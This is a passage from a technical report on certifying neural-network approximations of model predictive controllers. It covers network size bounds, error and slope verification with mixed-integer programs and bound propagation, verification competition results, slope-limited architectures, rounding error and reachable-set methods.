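The network's commands must also stay within the permitted limits. The MPC law often commands exactly the limit, so even a tiny error could push the network's command beyond it. Li and You solve this by changing the training target, moving each of the law's commands to the nearest point of a tightened set. This set contains the commands that stay permitted after any shift of up to ε. If the limits are |u| ≤ 1, the tightened set is |u| ≤ 1 − ε. A network within ε of the new target never violates the original limits. The total error δ consists of the network's error relative to the new target and the shift of the target.

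The required size then follows from the approximation rate of Shen, Yang and Zhang. With n states and m commands, choose whole numbers N and L such that

N² L² log₃(N + 2) ≥ (524 · √(nm) · (D/d) · R · K / δ)ⁿ.

Here K is the Lipschitz constant of the law and R the largest distance from the origin to a state in the starting set. D and d are the largest and smallest distances from zero to the edge of the permitted commands, so D/d is 1 for a single command with symmetric limits. The theorem states that some network with the following dimensions meets the command limits, keeps the state in the starting set and brings it to v ≤ c₆δ²:

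- width m · 3ⁿ⁺³ · max(n⌊N^(1/n)⌋, N + 2)
- depth 11L + 19 + 2n

For a fixed width, halving δ multiplies L by 2^(n/2), a factor of 2 for two states and 64 for twelve. Extra depth adds less computation than extra width, because the number of multiplications grows linearly with depth but quadratically with width.

Part of the bound comes from the tightening. If the permitted commands form a box, a few more ReLU units at the output can clip each command to its limits. Clipping never increases the error, because the law's commands are already within the limits. Fabiani and Goulart recommend clipping, and Li and You list it as future work. Clipping would remove a factor of 2D/d inside the brackets, which would reduce the right-hand side by a factor of four for the double integrator and about three million for the system with twelve states and three commands (own calculation).

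### From 10¹⁵ parameters to 177

For the double integrator, the theorem allows errors of up to δ = 7.79 × 10⁻³, or 0.8 per cent of the largest command. The right-hand side of the size condition is then 2.16 × 10¹². Li and You's example network has N = 2,740 and L = 200, which gives about 2,200 layers of 666,000 units and 9.9 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The parameter count is lowest at N = 3, which gives 4.5 million layers of 1,215 units and 6.6 × 10¹² parameters (own calculation). Even with networks this large, the theorem guarantees only that v eventually falls to a quarter of its largest starting value at this δ (own calculation).

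The network with 177 parameters was trained with the limits tightened by ε = 8.91 × 10⁻⁴, using a smooth version of the largest error instead of the average error. The mixed-integer programs also showed that its command never exceeds 0.9991. The total error is at most 9.05 × 10⁻⁴, of which 1.43 × 10⁻⁵ comes from the network and the rest from the tightening.

The following table shows where the gap comes from. The middle three rows are this report's own calculations for δ = 7.79 × 10⁻³.

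| What the network must follow | Size |
|---|---|
| This law, by training and checking | 177 parameters |
| The hardest law with the same slope bound, by any method | at least 37,000 weights of 32 bits |
| Any law with this slope bound, by interpolation on a grid | about 3 × 10⁸ non-zero weights |
| Any law with this slope bound, by the theorem with the fewest parameters | 6.6 × 10¹² parameters |
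| Any law with this slope bound, by the theorem with the published choice | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ parameters |

The figure rises from 177 to 37,000 when only the law's slope is known. The actual law has 115 critical regions, and its command is at a limit on 72 per cent of the starting set, so most of the state space needs hardly any pieces. The second row uses the bumps from the previous section. At least 1.2 million of them fit into the starting set, and the network must store one bit for each.

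The remaining steps come from the proofs. The theorem's figures count every connection between neighbouring layers, even those with weight zero, so it is fairer to compare units. Interpolation on a grid takes about 9 × 10⁷ units, while the published choice has 1.5 × 10⁹ (own calculation). The rate behind the theorem is better than a grid's, but its constants are so large that it would give fewer units than the grid only at errors roughly sixteen times smaller.

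The numerical factors matter even more with twelve states. Li and You find that the right-hand side is about 10⁶⁷ for their chain of masses. The numerical factors account for 45 of these 67 orders of magnitude, and the ratio RK/δ accounts for the other 22 (own calculation). Even if a better proof removed all the numerical factors, the bound would still be about 10²².

The theorem doesn't imply that a smaller network would fail, so the certificate for the small network doesn't contradict it. But the certificate covers only one control law, so it doesn't establish how large a network another plant would need.

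The closed loop also performs better than guaranteed. With the total error of 9.05 × 10⁻⁴, the guaranteed set is v ≤ 0.63, which extends at most 0.77 from the origin and covers 1 per cent of the area of the starting set. Li and You simulated 60 trajectories from near the edge of the starting set. All entered the guaranteed set within nine steps and then continued to the origin. At the proved rate of convergence, v would take about 175 steps to fall to twice the guaranteed level (own calculation).

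One can also prove most of this last part (own calculation). In the set where v ≤ 0.63, the MPC law is the linear feedback −(0.617x₁ + 1.270x₂), and its commands stay below 0.85. The tightening does not affect such commands, so the error is only 1.43 × 10⁻⁵. In the linear closed loop, errors of size e can keep the state at most about 2.6e from the origin. The state therefore ends up within 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the origin, about 20,000 times closer than the general theorem guarantees. Switching to the linear feedback inside this set, as Schwan and colleagues do, would bring the state exactly to the origin.

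### Letting the permitted error grow with the distance

If the state has to reach a very small target set, a uniform error bound must be very small everywhere, even far from the target, where a larger error would be acceptable. Li and You therefore let the permitted error vary with the state's distance from the origin. It is a small constant near the origin, c₈‖x‖ at middle distances, and a larger constant far away.

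The constant c₈ must satisfy c₄c₈ + c₅c₈² < c₁c₃/c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the constants in c₁‖x‖² ≤ v(x) ≤ c₂‖x‖². For the double integrator, this limits the error to 0.0012 times the distance from the origin. Close to the origin, the actual limit is 0.617 times the distance, about 500 times as large. An error of that size can cancel the feedback from the position, and no smaller error can prevent convergence (own calculation for the limit and its explanation). The general condition is much stricter because a single set of constants must work for the whole starting set.

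An ordinary network can meet this varying bound if its output and input are rescaled. The output is multiplied by a factor β(x), which is 1 far from the origin and small close to it, so a uniform network error becomes small near the origin. The network must then approximate the control law divided by β, and this quotient is much steeper near the origin. A second function therefore stretches the input space around the origin radially by the factor 2/β, which makes the quotient no steeper than the original law in the stretched coordinates. The stretched region is larger, but its radius grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

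For the chain of masses, Li and You compare target balls of radius 0.1 and 0.001. Moving to the smaller ball raises the right-hand side of the size condition from 10⁸⁰ to 10¹⁰⁴ with a uniform error, and from 10⁷³ to 10⁷⁷ with scaling. They trained networks with 77,187 parameters for both schemes.

| | Uniform, 0.1 | Scaled, 0.1 | Uniform, 0.001 | Scaled, 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the origin at rest | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
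| Largest error on test states | 0.011 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.18 |
| Test states within the permitted error | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.02% | 99.4% |

The scaled networks are far more accurate than the uniform ones near the origin, but less accurate far from it. Starting at a distance of 10⁻³, the uniform networks accumulate about 340 and 560 times the cost of MPC over 1,000 steps, because the system they control settles at the wrong point. The scaled networks stay within 4 per cent of the MPC cost. From the edge of the starting set, both kinds accumulate less than 0.1 per cent more cost than MPC.

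None of the four networks meets its permitted error at every test state, so the theorems do not apply to them. The scaled controller is also harder to verify (own remark). Its scaling functions contain norms and logarithms, so it is no longer piecewise affine, and a mixed-integer linear program cannot represent it exactly. Switching to the linear feedback near the origin avoids this, provided the network brings the state into the region where the linear feedback satisfies all limits. Li and You instead suggest adding the linear feedback to the network's output, so that the network only has to learn the remainder.

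### Nonlinear plants: comparing costs instead of commands

If the plant is nonlinear, the MPC law is generally not piecewise affine, and the optimisation may have several local optima. The exact methods for linear MPC then no longer apply. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Margellos and Cannon, 2026) compares the cost of the network's plan with the optimal cost, so it needs neither a bound on the command error nor a Lipschitz constant of the law.

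Their network outputs a command for every step of the horizon. Suppose that the resulting plan respects all limits and costs at most η‖x‖² + β more than the optimal plan, where x is now the deviation from the target. If each step costs at least q‖x‖² and η is less than q, then the optimal cost V satisfies

V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − (q − η)‖x‖² + β.

The proof uses the same extended plan as the variant of Schwan and colleagues' test. The η part of the excess cost is proportional to ‖x‖² and only slows convergence. The β part does not vanish at the target, so the state converges only to a neighbourhood of the target with radius proportional to √β. This square root is consistent with Li and You's result, because near an optimum unaffected by any limit, a command error of δ raises the cost in proportion to δ² (own remark).

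The theorem requires a plan that respects the limits, but a network's plan often doesn't. Wang and colleagues correct the network's plan while the machine is running. They simulate the plan on the nonlinear model, linearize the model along the resulting trajectory, and solve a convex problem to find the closest plan that meets the limits in the linearized model. They then simulate the new plan and repeat. If the first plan is close enough to a valid one and the model is smooth enough, the plans converge to a valid one, and the violation after each round is roughly proportional to the square of the violation before it.

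Their example is a pair of water tanks. A pump fills the first tank, which drains into the second. The network has one hidden layer of 200 units and plans ten steps ahead. A numerical solver found valid plans for 6,372 of 10,000 random starting levels, and these formed the training set. Without correction, 38.56 per cent of the network's plans for these starting levels were valid, rising to 99.92 per cent after at most ten rounds of correction.

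| Method | Average time (ms) | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical solver | 140.26 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Network alone | 0.04 | 2.45 |
| Network with correction | 1.33 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

Correction takes up most of the computing time, but the whole computation is still about 105 times faster than the solver. Wang and colleagues measured these success rates on the training states, so the rates may overstate how often correction works on new states.

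Applying the stability theorem still requires a bound on the excess cost over a whole region of states. This takes a lower bound on the optimal cost and an upper bound on the cost of the network's plan. For the lower bound, Wang and colleagues enclose the nonlinear dynamics between convex bounds, which gives a convex problem whose optimal cost never exceeds the true optimal cost. They then split the ranges of states and commands into smaller parts, where the enclosure is tighter. After 200 rounds, the bound on the excess cost was zero over much of the region but still positive near the target.

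To get the upper bound, Wang and colleagues sample 165 random states in each part of the region and fit an affine function that lies above the cost of the network's plan at those states. With 99 per cent confidence, the resulting bound on the excess cost holds for at least 95 per cent of the states in that part. The stability theorem requires the bound to hold for every state, since a trajectory may pass through one of the exceptions. Wang and colleagues point out that their probabilistic result does not by itself establish stability.

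The 99 per cent confidence also applies to each part separately, so adding up the failure probabilities of 200 parts gives no overall confidence. Taking about 290 samples per part instead of 165 would give 99 per cent confidence for all 200 together (own calculation). More samples can also reduce the share of exceptional states, but can't bring it to zero. Doing so would take a bound on how fast the cost of the network's plan changes between samples, which is again a Lipschitz constant.

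## Computing or limiting the error and slope of a trained network

Fabiani and Goulart's stability conditions depend on a trained network's largest approximation error and the slope of that error near the target. Mixed-integer programs can compute both exactly for networks with tens of units, but the computation can grow exponentially with network size. Larger networks need upper bounds that take less computation, or an architecture that limits the slope from the start.

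### One yes-or-no variable per unit

Let z be the weighted sum plus constant that enters a ReLU unit, and let y = max(0, z) be its output. Suppose that z stays between a negative number a and a positive number b on the states considered. With a variable s that can only be 0 or 1, four linear inequalities describe the unit exactly:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ b · s
- y ≤ z − a · (1 − s)

For s = 1, the inequalities reduce to y = z with z ≥ 0, so the unit is on. For s = 0, they reduce to y = 0 with z ≤ 0, so it is off. The outputs y enter the next layer's weighted sums linearly, so the whole network can be written as linear inequalities with one binary variable per unit. Fabiani and Goulart use a slightly longer version with six inequalities per unit.

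To find the largest error, the program must also contain the MPC law. A table of critical regions would do, but for larger problems nobody can compute one. Fabiani and Goulart instead encode the conditions that an optimal command satisfies. In the one-state example from the first section, with |x| ≤ 4, the main condition is

4u + 2x + μ₁ − μ₂ = 0.

The multipliers μ₁ and μ₂ measure how strongly the limits u ≤ 1 and u ≥ −1 constrain the command. They are never negative, and each can be positive only if its limit is active. Another yes-or-no variable t expresses this for the upper limit through the constraints 0 ≤ μ₁ ≤ 4t and 0 ≤ 1 − u ≤ 2(1 − t). The lower limit is handled the same way (own example).

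A solver then finds the largest difference between the network's command and the optimal command, and the state where it occurs. Fabiani and Goulart suggest adding this state to the training data if the difference is too large.

Computing the slope takes more variables than computing the error. For the MPC law, the program contains one copy of the optimality conditions for each state coordinate. In each copy, that coordinate increases by 1 and the same limits stay active, so the change in the command is one column of the gain matrix. For the network, the gain on a piece is the product of the weight matrices with the rows of switched-off units set to zero, which linear inequalities can also express. The program stays linear only for norms built from sums and absolute values, such as the largest-coordinate norm, which rules out the Euclidean norm.

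The computed gain can be too large if units switch at exactly the same point. The network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so its slope is 1. But at x = 0 the program can count both units as on, add their slopes and return 2 (own example). Fabiani and Goulart assume that no such coincidences occur, which is true for almost all choices of weights. An overestimate would only make the stability test stricter.

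On a laptop, computing the error took between 13 seconds for a network with 41 units and 35 minutes for one with 63. Computing the slope on a small set around the target took between 0.8 seconds and 23 minutes. The number of commands affected the computing time much more than the number of states. Adding a second command to the same pair of masses raised the time to compute the error from 13 to 225 seconds, although the network had only one more unit.

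### Bound tightening and branch-and-bound

With N units there are 2ᴺ combinations of yes and no, and solvers avoid trying most of them by using bounds. If s may take any value between 0 and 1, the four inequalities no longer describe the unit exactly. They leave a triangle of possible values, with the upper edge

y ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a).

At z = 0, where the true output is 0, this allows y to reach 1/2 if a = −1 and b = 1, and 5 if a = −10 and b = 10. Tight values of a and b therefore make the relaxed problem much more accurate. If z never changes sign within the tightened range, the unit needs no yes-or-no variable.

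To illustrate how a proof proceeds (own example), suppose the task is to prove that the triangular bump max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2) never exceeds 1 for x between 0 and 3.

1. Interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately. The three outputs are at most 3, at least 0 and at most 1, so the bump is at most 3 − 0 + 1 = 4.
2. Linear bounds keep track of x. The last unit's output is at most x/3, by the triangle formula, and the middle unit's output is at least (2/3)(x − 1). In the sum, x cancels and the bound is 4/3.
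3. Branching splits the problem according to whether the last unit is on. If it is off, then x ≤ 2, and the lower bound (x − 1)/2 for the middle unit gives a maximum of 1. If it is on, all three units are on and the bump is 0.

Any factor between 0 and 1 could replace the 2/3 in the linear bound and still give a valid lower bound for the middle unit. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the annual verification competition VNN-COMP in both 2025 and 2026, optimises such factors by gradient ascent on graphics processors and combines the resulting bounds with branching. For smaller networks, it passes the tightened bounds to a mixed-integer solver. In 2025, its developers added a method that uses linear bounds to cut away parts of the input region that need no further search (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, *Clip-and-Verify*). According to the developers, as reported in *The 6th International Verification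 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), this method cut the running time for proofs about neural Lyapunov functions by more than half.

A verifier can branch on the inputs instead of the units by dividing the region of states into smaller boxes. This helps because many units stop switching inside a small box. It suits controllers with few state variables, since the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

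### The sizes that current verifiers attempt

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists the problems the organisers set for thirteen tools. The last column is the total time limit divided by the number of problems (own calculation).

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
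| Lyapunov stability of neural controllers | 275 | 6 | 27 s |
| Neural certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 90 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 2 min |
| Approximation of neural controllers | 203,000 | 4 | 15 min |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 min |
| Classification of small images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s |
| Classification of large images | 138 million | 150,000 | 20 min |

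The tools had to attempt networks of these sizes, but they may not have succeeded. The image networks are also less relevant to control than their size suggests. A typical image problem is to check whether the classification stays the same in a tiny neighbourhood of one picture, where most units never switch. A proof about a controller usually has to cover the whole state set (own remark). The set on Lyapunov stability is closest to this subject, and its network has 275 parameters, not many more than the 177 of Li and You's controller.

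### What makes verification hard

Zhou and colleagues note that verification is NP-complete. The running time of every known algorithm grows exponentially in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can avoid this. The standard proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with three variables or negated variables per clause can be true. Each variable in the formula becomes one input of a network, so larger formulas need networks with more inputs as well as more units. Computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is also NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT.

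A controller usually has a small, fixed number of inputs, and the proof does not settle how much computation verification needs when only the number of units grows. Ferlez and Shoukry prove in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* that, for two kinds of network with a fixed number of inputs, the computation needed for verification grows only polynomially with the number of units.

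The simpler kind of network has one hidden layer. With n state variables, its N units divide the state space into at most on the order of Nⁿ regions. The network is affine on each region, so a linear program can check whether its output stays within given limits there. An existing algorithm lists all the regions without trying all 2ᴺ combinations of units being on or off.

The same idea works for the two-level lattice networks from the size theorem. A lattice network with N affine functions can switch from one to another only on the N(N − 1)/2 hyperplanes where two of them are equal, so the number of regions is at most on the order of N²ⁿ.

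Both algorithms remain exponential in the number of states, so they do not contradict the result for 3-SAT. Ferlez and Shoukry also stress that a running time polynomial in the size of the network can understate how hard the problem is. A lattice network can need exponentially more units than an equivalent deep one. For example, the sawtooth from the section on layers takes 20 units in a deep network but 1,024 affine functions in a lattice network.

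For deep networks, fixing the number of inputs does not help, even with only one input (own argument). The layers can extract the digits of that input one at a time and use each as the value of a variable in a formula. In base 3 with only the digits 0 and 2, each digit needs only a few units with small weights, and a small penalty rules out inputs in the gaps between valid digits. Deciding whether the output can reach 1 then decides whether the formula can be true.

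### Enlarging a network to be safe

A network as large as a size theorem prescribes still needs verification after training, and larger networks are harder to verify.

Doubling the number of affine functions in a lattice network multiplies the bound on the number of regions by 4ⁿ for n states, which is 16 for two states and 4,096 for six (own calculation). The pendulum's trained network, with 400 affine functions, has up to 3.2 billion regions. A network with the 175,232 functions that the 2021 theorem gives for a slope bound of 4.9 has up to 1.2 × 10²⁰. A modern verifier would not visit all of them, but no theorem establishes how many it can skip.

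Mixed-integer programs lead to the same conclusion. Li and You's small network needs 24 yes-or-no variables for its units, while a network of the size published from their theorem would need 1.5 billion. Unused units do not always add to the computation, because bound tightening removes any unit that never switches between on and off over the state set. But training usually does nothing to keep the extra units unused.

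It is therefore better to start with a small network and compute its error. If the error is too large, the designer can add the states where it is largest to the training data and retrain, and use more units only if that fails. The size theorem assures the designer that this search will end at some size, but that size may be far beyond what a verifier can handle.

### Upper bounds on the slope

When a network is too large for its gain to be computed exactly, an upper bound on the slope is often enough. The bound that takes the least computation is the product of the norms of the weight matrices. ReLU never increases distances, so each layer stretches them by at most the norm of its weight matrix, and the whole network stretches them by at most the product of those norms.

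The function |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) has slope 1 in absolute value. Its first weight matrix has entries 1 and −1, and its second has entries 1 and 1. Both matrices have size √2 in the Euclidean norm, and they have sizes 1 and 2 in the largest-coordinate norm, so the product of their sizes bounds the slope by 2 either way. This bound is too large because it allows for both units being on at the same time with their effects adding up, which never happens. Applying the same network ten times in a row still computes |x|, but the product bound grows to 1,024 (own example).

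A semidefinite program, which is a convex optimisation over matrices, can give a tighter bound on the slope. Between any two inputs, the change in a ReLU unit's output lies between zero and the change in its weighted sum. For |x|, if the input rises by 1, one unit's output rises by at most 1 and the other's falls by at most 1, so their sum changes by at most 1. The program combines such limits for all units, in quadratic form, and finds the exact slope here. But it does not account for which units can be on together. For the network max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x, the second unit's fall adds to the first's rise, so the bound is 2 instead of 1. The program's matrix has a row and a column for every unit, so computation time rises quickly for wide or deep networks.

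Local bounds can be much tighter. For x between 0.1 and 1, one unit is always active and the other is always inactive. Once the inactive unit is removed, even the product of norms is exact.

| Bound on the slope | \|x\| | x, written with two units |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 1 |
| Product of norms | 2 | 2 |
| Semidefinite program | 1 | 2 |
| Mixed-integer program | 1 | 2, because of x = 0 |
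| Any of these for x from 0.1 to 1 | 1 | 1 |

All values in the table are own calculations.

Local bounds also suit the stability condition better, because the condition limits the slope of the error only near the target. Fabiani and Goulart computed the slope only on the set where, according to the error bound, the state ends up. This set was very small for most of their networks. With a larger set around the target, the computation took longer and the condition was harder to satisfy.

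The product bound depends on how one writes the function. For the saturated one-state law of slope 1/2, the formula with two units side by side has a product of 1, twice the true slope. The same law is also

u = max(0, 2 − max(0, x/2 + 1)) − 1,

which takes two layers with one unit each. Its product is 1/2, exactly the slope of the law (own example).

### Networks with a built-in slope limit

A designer can use an architecture whose slope never exceeds a chosen value, instead of measuring the slope after training. The simplest way is to limit the norm of each layer. In *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates*, Moore, Lee and Chen (2026) rescale each row of a weight matrix so that its absolute values add up to at most a number c, which training adjusts for each layer. The product of these numbers bounds the network's slope when changes in the input and output are measured by their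 largest coordinate. A penalty during training pushes the product below a chosen target, but the product is a valid bound even if it stays above the target.

The budget has to be larger than the desired slope, because the product overestimates the slope. Any network with one hidden layer needs a product of at least 1 to represent the saturated law of slope 1/2, since each of the law's two kinks adds 1/2 to the product (own calculation). With a budget of 1/2, representing the law would require the two-layer form above, which training may not find.

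Orthogonal layers avoid some of this waste because their weight matrices preserve Euclidean length, so they don't shrink the signal. ReLU units would still discard negative values, so many of these networks sort pairs of values instead. For |x|, the first layer computes x/√2 and −x/√2, sorting puts the larger one first, and the last layer subtracts the smaller from the larger and divides by √2. Every layer has norm 1, and the result is exactly |x| (own example).

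Strict limits of this kind have practical drawbacks. Moore and colleagues say networks with orthonormal weights are sometimes unstable and unable to express enough functions. They also say spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its largest singular value, is approximate and sensitive to its settings.

Limiting a network's slope below that of the law it approximates also forces an error, whatever the architecture. If the law has slope K along an interval of length ℓ and the network's slope is at most K′, the error is at least (K − K′)ℓ/2 at one end of the interval. The one-state law has slope 1/2 over a length of 4, so a network limited to slope 0.4 is off by at least 0.2 somewhere (own calculation).

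### Measurements on legged robots and learned policies

Moore and colleagues limited the slope of a learned model of a four-legged robot and of the network that estimates the robot's state. An MPC solver uses the model to choose commands, so the limit applies to the plant's constant and does not bound the slope of the resulting feedback law. A foot hitting the ground changes the robot's motion abruptly, and a network without the limit reproduces this with steep, erratic derivatives that mislead the solver.

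With a budget of 10,000, the slope-limited model had an average one-step prediction error of 0.571, compared with 0.476 for an unrestricted network trained the same way, but it controlled the robot better. When the robot trotted left at one metre per second, its body and hips stayed off the ground in all five trials with the limited model and in none with the unrestricted one. In a forward trot with the gradient-based solver, both models succeeded every time, and the limited model reduced the cost by about 10 per cent. Models with a much tighter budget learned slowly, and those with a much looser one behaved like unrestricted networks.

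Each task had only five trials, but a second comparison, among larger networks, supports the result. One of these networks stayed far above its slope budget for most of training. It had the lowest prediction error of all the networks compared but also the highest control cost, 89.5 against 11.8 for a network of the same size that met its budget. A small prediction error is therefore not enough for a model inside an MPC solver if its derivatives are poor.

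*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) studies networks that output commands directly. Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error, often produces commands that oscillate rapidly and wear out the hardware. The method adds two penalties during training. One pulls each command towards a prediction made from the previous state, and the other discourages abrupt changes in the trend of the commands.

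The oscillation score gives more weight to high frequencies. Across six simulated tasks with the training algorithm PPO, the method lowered this score by 43.3 per cent on average. For a hopping robot, the score fell from 1.709 to 0.179, while the average return (the total reward per run) fell from 2,902 to 2,691. The returns vary by about 1,000 from run to run, so this loss is uncertain. For a walking robot, the score fell by 80 per cent and the return rose from 2,654 to 3,128. A simulated robot arm's average distance from the target fell from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres.

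Their results for LipsNet, an architecture with a built-in slope limit, are less encouraging. Trained with another algorithm, SAC, LipsNet earned a return of 2,798 on the hopping task, compared with 3,349 for the ordinary network, and its oscillation score was almost the same. On the walking task, both its return and its oscillation score were worse. Adding the two penalties to LipsNet roughly halved its oscillation scores and raised its returns on both tasks.

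The penalties do not bound the network's slope. Kwak and Hwang measure the commands along simulated runs, and a network can be smooth on all of those runs but steep at states outside them. A proof would require computing or bounding the slope of the trained network with the methods above.

### An unstable plant needs a minimum gain

A small slope reduces the effect of sensor noise, but an unstable plant limits how small the slope can be. Suppose a feedback law with slope at most K controls the plant x⁺ = ax + u, where a > 1, so that the state moves away from the origin without control. If two trajectories are a distance d apart, the plant stretches this distance to ad and the commands can reduce it by at most Kd, so the trajectories are at least (a − K)d apart at the next step.

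If K is less than a − 1, the distance grows by a fixed factor at every step. At most one starting state can lead to a trajectory that stays within bounds, so the controller fails from almost every starting state (own proof). For a = 1.2, the slope must be at least 0.2. The pendulum's minimum slope of 4.9 torque units per radian comes from the same conflict between the plant and the slope limit.

The argument holds for every feedback law, including non-linear ones, so adding units or improving training cannot remove the limit. A designer who uses the product of norms must set the budget far enough above this minimum to allow for the looseness of the bound. Otherwise the architecture may exclude every stabilising controller even if the budget exceeds the minimum.

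### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The proofs in this section treat the network as a function of real numbers, but hardware rounds the result of every operation to limited precision, so the result of a calculation can depend on the order of its operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10⁸ + 1 − 10⁸ gives 0 if the addition comes first, and 1 if 10⁸ is first subtracted from 10⁸ (own example). A ReLU unit that receives this sum minus 1/2 would be off in the first case and on in the second.

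The competition organisers faced this problem when tools disagreed about a property. In earlier years, they accepted a counterexample even if its input was outside the allowed limits by a small tolerance. Two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one tool proved the original property and another refuted a slightly relaxed one. Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy its limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool gets its points, but the result does not count against tools that claim a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network, and that many verification algorithms assume real arithmetic.

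Some verifiers account for rounding. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor, its developers claim. Another participant, SobolBox, reports a property as true when its search finds no violation, and its developer says such results are not proofs. "Verified" can therefore mean different things in different tools' output, and a designer has to check which arithmetic and method the tool used.

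A safety margin is usually enough to handle rounding error in a controller (own remark). If rounding changes the command by at most γ and the designer proves an error of at most δ − γ in exact arithmetic, the network on the hardware stays within δ. Single precision rounds each number by at most about six parts in a hundred million, so γ is small unless the weights are very large or the network is very deep. Converting the weights to a shorter format, such as eight bits, changes the function much more, so the proof has to use the converted weights.

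A slope bound needs a similar correction, because a network in floating-point arithmetic is a staircase with tiny steps. Two neighbouring inputs can produce commands that differ by a whole step, so strictly speaking the computed function may violate the Lipschitz constant of the real one. It still satisfies

‖u(x) − u(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖ + 2γ,

which is sufficient for following a trajectory or bounding the effect of sensor noise, as long as the proof includes the additional 2γ.

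## Verifying the closed loop with reachable sets and Lyapunov functions

A bound on a network's error or slope holds on a fixed set of states, but in the closed loop each command changes the network's next input and can drive the state out of that set. On |x| ≤ 2, the laws u = −x/2 and u = x/2 have the same range and the same Lipschitz constant. With the plant x⁺ = x + u, the first law halves the state at every step, while the second increases any nonzero state by half at every step until it leaves the set (own example). A proof about the closed loop must therefore treat the network and the plant together, either by computing all the states the loop can reach over time or by finding a Lyapunov function that decreases along every trajectory.

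### Following a set of states forward

The exact reachable set usually has a complicated shape, so tools compute an enclosure, a simpler set that certainly contains it. They repeat the same few steps:

1. Enclose the starting states in a simple set, such as a box.
2. Enclose the commands that the network can output on this set.
3. Enclose the states to which the plant can move under these commands in one sampling period.
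4. Use the result as the new set and return to step 2.

If no enclosure up to the final time contains an unsafe state, the closed loop is safe until then. If one does, the check is inconclusive, because the enclosure may also contain states the closed loop never reaches.

In an example constructed for this report, the saturated one-state law controls the plant x⁺ = x + u from starting states between 1 and 3. The commands lie between −1 and −0.5, so interval arithmetic puts the next state between 1 − 1 = 0 and 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The true range is 0.5 to 2. The computed interval is too wide because interval arithmetic combines the smallest state with the strongest command, which occurs only at larger states.

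A linear enclosure bounds the command as a linear function of the state, plus or minus an error. One of the network's two units switches at x = 2, and the triangle relaxation from the previous section bounds the command to within 1/8 of −x/4 − 3/8. The next state is therefore within 1/8 of 3x/4 − 3/8, which gives the range 0.25 to 2. Splitting the starting set at x = 2 makes the result exact, because neither unit switches inside either half.

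### How Lipschitz errors accumulate

Suppose a proof uses only the Lipschitz constants Kₓ and Kᵤ for one step of the plant and K for the controller. Two trajectories a distance d apart are then at most (Kₓ + KᵤK)d apart one step later. For x⁺ = x + u and u = −0.2x, this bound grows by a factor of 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 per step, or 1.2⁵⁰ ≈ 9,100 over 50 steps. The actual distance is multiplied by 0.8 at each step. After 50 steps, a starting range 0.01 wide has shrunk to about 10⁻⁷, while the bound allows a width of 91 (own example).

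All three constants are already exact, so better estimates would not help. The calculation uses the size of the controller's slope but not its sign, so it must also cover the controller u = 0.2x, under which the distance grows by a factor of 1.2 per step.

New errors accumulate in the same way. If each step adds an error of 0.001, the bound allows a total of 45 after 50 steps, but the actual total stays below 0.005. For Li and You's double integrator, the constants of the plant and control law make the bound grow by a factor of 3.2 per step, or about 110,000 over ten steps, although the closed loop converges (own calculations). The size theorem of Ferlez and colleagues avoids this growth only because its specification allows the comparison to restart at every sample.

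Using one Lipschitz constant for the whole closed-loop step gives the correct 0.8 here. With several states, that constant can exceed 1 even when the loop is stable. The linear loop that moves (x₁, x₂) to (x₁/2 + 2x₂, x₂/2) converges to the origin, but it first moves the state (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), which is more than twice as far from the origin. One remedy is to measure distance in a norm in which every step contracts. For a linear loop, finding such a norm amounts to finding a Lyapunov function (own remark).

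### Enclosures that keep the dependence

Boxes also overestimate the reachable set when the plant rotates the state. If each step rotates a square of states by 45 degrees, the upright box needed to enclose the previous box after rotation is √2 times as wide. After eight steps the square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times too wide (own example). Many tools therefore use zonotopes. A zonotope contains every point obtained by adding multiples of several fixed vectors to a centre, with each multiplier between −1 and 1. Its image under a linear map is another zonotope, which can be computed exactly by mapping the centre and the vectors. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of the multipliers, so they can represent curved sets.

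A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus a remainder interval that bounds the polynomial's error. For x⁺ = x + u and u = −0.2x, the polynomial after 50 steps is 0.8⁵⁰ times the starting state, because the tool combines the x terms before bounding them. For a differential equation, the tool picks a candidate remainder interval and checks that integrating the equation maps the interval into itself, which proves that it is wide enough. The tool computes all the bounds for this check from the plant's equations, so the user doesn't have to supply a Lipschitz constant.

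The remainder interval no longer depends on the starting state, so it can still grow from step to step like a Lipschitz error (own remark). This matters most when the plant is strongly nonlinear, the starting set is large, or the controller takes many steps.

### Four tools on the same plants

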